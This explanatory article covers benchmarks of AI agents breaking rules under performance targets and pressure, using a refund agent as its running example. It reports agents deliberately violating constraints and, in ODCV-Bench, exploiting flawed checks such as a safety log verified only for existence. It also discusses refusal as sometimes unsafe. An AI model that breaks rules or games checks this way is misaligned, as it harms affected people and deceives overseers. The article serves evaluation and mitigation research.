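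| Behaviour | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses completely | 3 | 0 |
| Completes the task directly but unsafely | 0–1 | 3 |
| Points out what is unclear and offers options | 3 | 2 |
| Gathers information first, then acts safely | 3 | 3 |

A refund agent in the last row would look up the order and confirm the customer's identity before paying. Refusal isn't always safe either. In Plaut's example, refusing a request to send firefighters to a burning building could be one of the least safe responses.

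### When a target conflicts with a rule

A colleague who wants more completed refunds might write a target into the agent's instructions. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) studies how agents behave under such targets. The benchmark, ODCV-Bench, has 40 simulated workplace tasks, nearly half of them in healthcare. Each task has a performance target that conflicts with its rules. In one, the agent has to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify.

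Across the twelve models, the share of runs with deliberate violations ranged from 0% (Claude Opus 4.7) to 62.8% (Grok 4.20). It was at least 25% for nine of the models.

Each task had two wordings. One ordered the agent to reach the target, and the other only mentioned what depended on it. Of 473 pairs of runs, 109 led to a violation under both wordings, 50 only under the direct order, and 30 only under the softer wording. Softening the instruction therefore doesn't reliably stop the agent from breaking rules.

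Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain most of these violations. When the eleven models that had committed violations later judged records of their own runs, they recognised between 61% and 96% of their violations as unethical. The setting also seemed to matter. In two tasks with almost the same statistical checks, models committed violations in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission and in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal. Two tasks are too few to explain the difference, but they suggest that agents should be retested for safety after a small change to their stated role.

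Changing the model can also change how often a fixed limit is violated. Li and colleagues compared nine of the models with their predecessors and found that the violation rate rose for four and fell for five. Most of these changes could be due to chance. The two clear changes were increases, from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5, and from 40.0% for Grok 4.1 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20.

Li and colleagues designed the tasks as a stress test, so the rates don't estimate what happens in ordinary use. Four language models judged the runs without human checks, although at least three of them agreed on 96.5% of runs. No violations were found for Claude Opus 4.7, but its true violation rate on such tasks could still be as high as 8.8%, far above the retailer's limit. Li and colleagues recommend training agents to treat safety requirements as restrictions on which strategies they may use, rather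 than as penalties to trade against reward. The results fit that recommendation, but the experiment compared finished models and didn't test any training method.

In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) compared the same models under low and high pressure. In one task, a travel agent is not allowed to book flights, but the customer has to arrive sooner than any train could get there. When a task was impossible within the rules, a well-explained refusal counted as reaching the goal.

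| Model | Rules followed, low pressure | Rules followed, high pressure | Goals reached, low pressure | Goals reached, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |

All five models, which are now old, followed fewer rules under high pressure. Jiang and Tang conclude that agents sacrifice safety to reach their goals, but the figures support this only for GPT-4o and, weakly, for Llama. The other three broke more rules and reached fewer goals, so the pressure may simply have made the task harder for them.

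Under high pressure, repeating the safety rules prominently in the instructions raised the share of rules followed from 32.8% to 40.9% for Qwen3-32B but lowered it from 54.5% to 51.1% for GPT-4o. Jiang and Tang also tried keeping signs of urgency away from the part of the agent that makes plans. This raised the share from 46.8% to 55.8% for Gemini, but only from 54.5% to 56.1% for GPT-4o. The refund agent's planner could similarly receive the order and the refund policy without the customer's threats.

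If the retailer tests its agent only on polite requests with no deadline, the violation rate it measures may be too low. The mix of requests the owner specifies should include angry customers, tight deadlines and failing tools, in roughly the proportions the agent will meet.

### Whether safety training survives later tuning

Plaut studied a different risk, that training an agent to be more helpful would undo its earlier safety training, as several studies had found in chat models. He used half of the ToolEmu tasks to train four small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4) and the other half to test them. Each training example paired two records, one of which scored higher than the other on safety, on helpfulness or on the average of the two.

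He had expected the original models to be safe, but they all scored poorly because they tended to act at the first opportunity. He therefore trained them for safety first and then for helpfulness, and measured how much of the gain in safety survived:

persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness training alone) / (safety after safety training alone − safety after helpfulness training alone)

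A value of 1 means that the helpfulness training preserved all of the safety gain, and 0 means that it erased the gain. The average was 0.84, so 84% of the gain remained. Results for single models ranged from 0.64 to 1.05. When the order of training was reversed, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain remained on average.

Keeping 84% of a safety gain may not be enough to stay within a limit. Suppose the refund agent would have a violation rate of 2% after helpfulness training alone and 0.4% after safety training alone. If 84% of that 1.6-point difference persisted after both, the rate would be 2 − 0.84 × 1.6 ≈ 0.66%, which fails the gate. The retailer therefore has to test the agent again after any further training, even training unrelated to safety.

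Plaut also found that the training configurations that made models safer made them less helpful, with a straight line accounting for 77% of the variation. Training on both measures at once only produced another point on that line. GPT-5.1 did well on both, scoring 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety. The training data included examples that did well on both, but the small models didn't learn to do the same.

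These results come from one benchmark and one training method, and Plaut hasn't ruled out that his helpfulness training was simply weak. They are also compatible with ODCV-Bench's findings, because an agent could keep most of its safety training through later tuning and still break a rule when it has no honest way to reach a target.

### Adding safety rules while the agent works

A team can also try to reduce violations without retraining the model. In *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model writes three to five safety rules for the task before it acts. It then produces several candidate actions, combines the best ones and rewrites the worst. Another model picks the final action, and the agent stops if every candidate breaks a rule.

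The tests used agents that improve their own work over several rounds. In one test, the agent repeatedly rewrote a tweet to attract more attention. The tweets tended to become more toxic in 76% of cases with plain GPT-4 and in 37% with the method. If toxicity drifted at random, it would rise in about half of the cases, so the method seems to have removed the upward trend.

On ToolEmu, GPT-4's unsafe behaviour fell from 22.2% to 7.0%, while its helpfulness score fell from 7.57 to 7.28. Three other models improved by similar or larger amounts. The exact effect is uncertain because a second set of results in the same paper gives 0.69% for GPT-4 instead of 6.99%. A much simpler method, prompting the model to put safety before the task, worked just as well on GPT-3.5 and left it more helpful, but worked less well on GPT-4.

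With three candidates, the recommended number, the extra steps also raised the agent's model calls per task from 4.6 to 24.4 and its time from 2.6 seconds to 9.3. Even so, the lowest rate of unsafe behaviour in the main results was 4.2%, about eight times what the retailer allows, although ToolEmu's tasks are probably riskier than ordinary refund requests.

Wan and colleagues' formula is a weighted score that subtracts an action's side effects from its reward at a fixed exchange rate, although they present the method as constrained optimisation. Only the rule that stops the agent when no candidate is acceptable behaves like a constraint.

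### What people do with a limit

People who improve an agent will probably use whatever room the limit leaves them. In the training example, stopping at 0.4% instead of 0.5% lowers the success rate by about one point. If a point is worth 1 cent per task, that loses about $1,000 a month at 100,000 tasks a month. A moving weight uses the room by design, since λ falls whenever the violation rate is under d. For people, this is a prediction from their incentives, because the studies of training and pressure observed models, not teams working under a limit.

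The other likely response is to move harm to where it isn't counted toward the limit. AI agents appear to do something similar. Li and colleagues deliberately left flaws in some of ODCV-Bench's automatic checks. One check, for example, confirmed that a safety log existed but not that its contents were genuine. Some agents exploited such flaws, satisfying the check without doing what it was meant to ensure.

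The retailer's staff could do this without intending to cheat. One person might have the agent pass difficult requests to employees, whose mistaken payments don't count as the agent's violations. Another might have the agent offer store credit where the policy forbids a refund, if the list of violations mentions only payments. Both changes would lower the measured violation rate, and either might be a good idea, but the company could lose as much money as before.

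The retailer can check for both responses with records it already has. If most of the versions it accepts in a year have measured violation rates just under the gate's maximum, people are probably using most of the violations the gate allows. To see whether harm has moved elsewhere, the retailer can track customer complaints, store credit and employee mistakes alongside the agent's violation rate. If the violation rate falls while one of these rises, the owner should look at what the limit leaves out.
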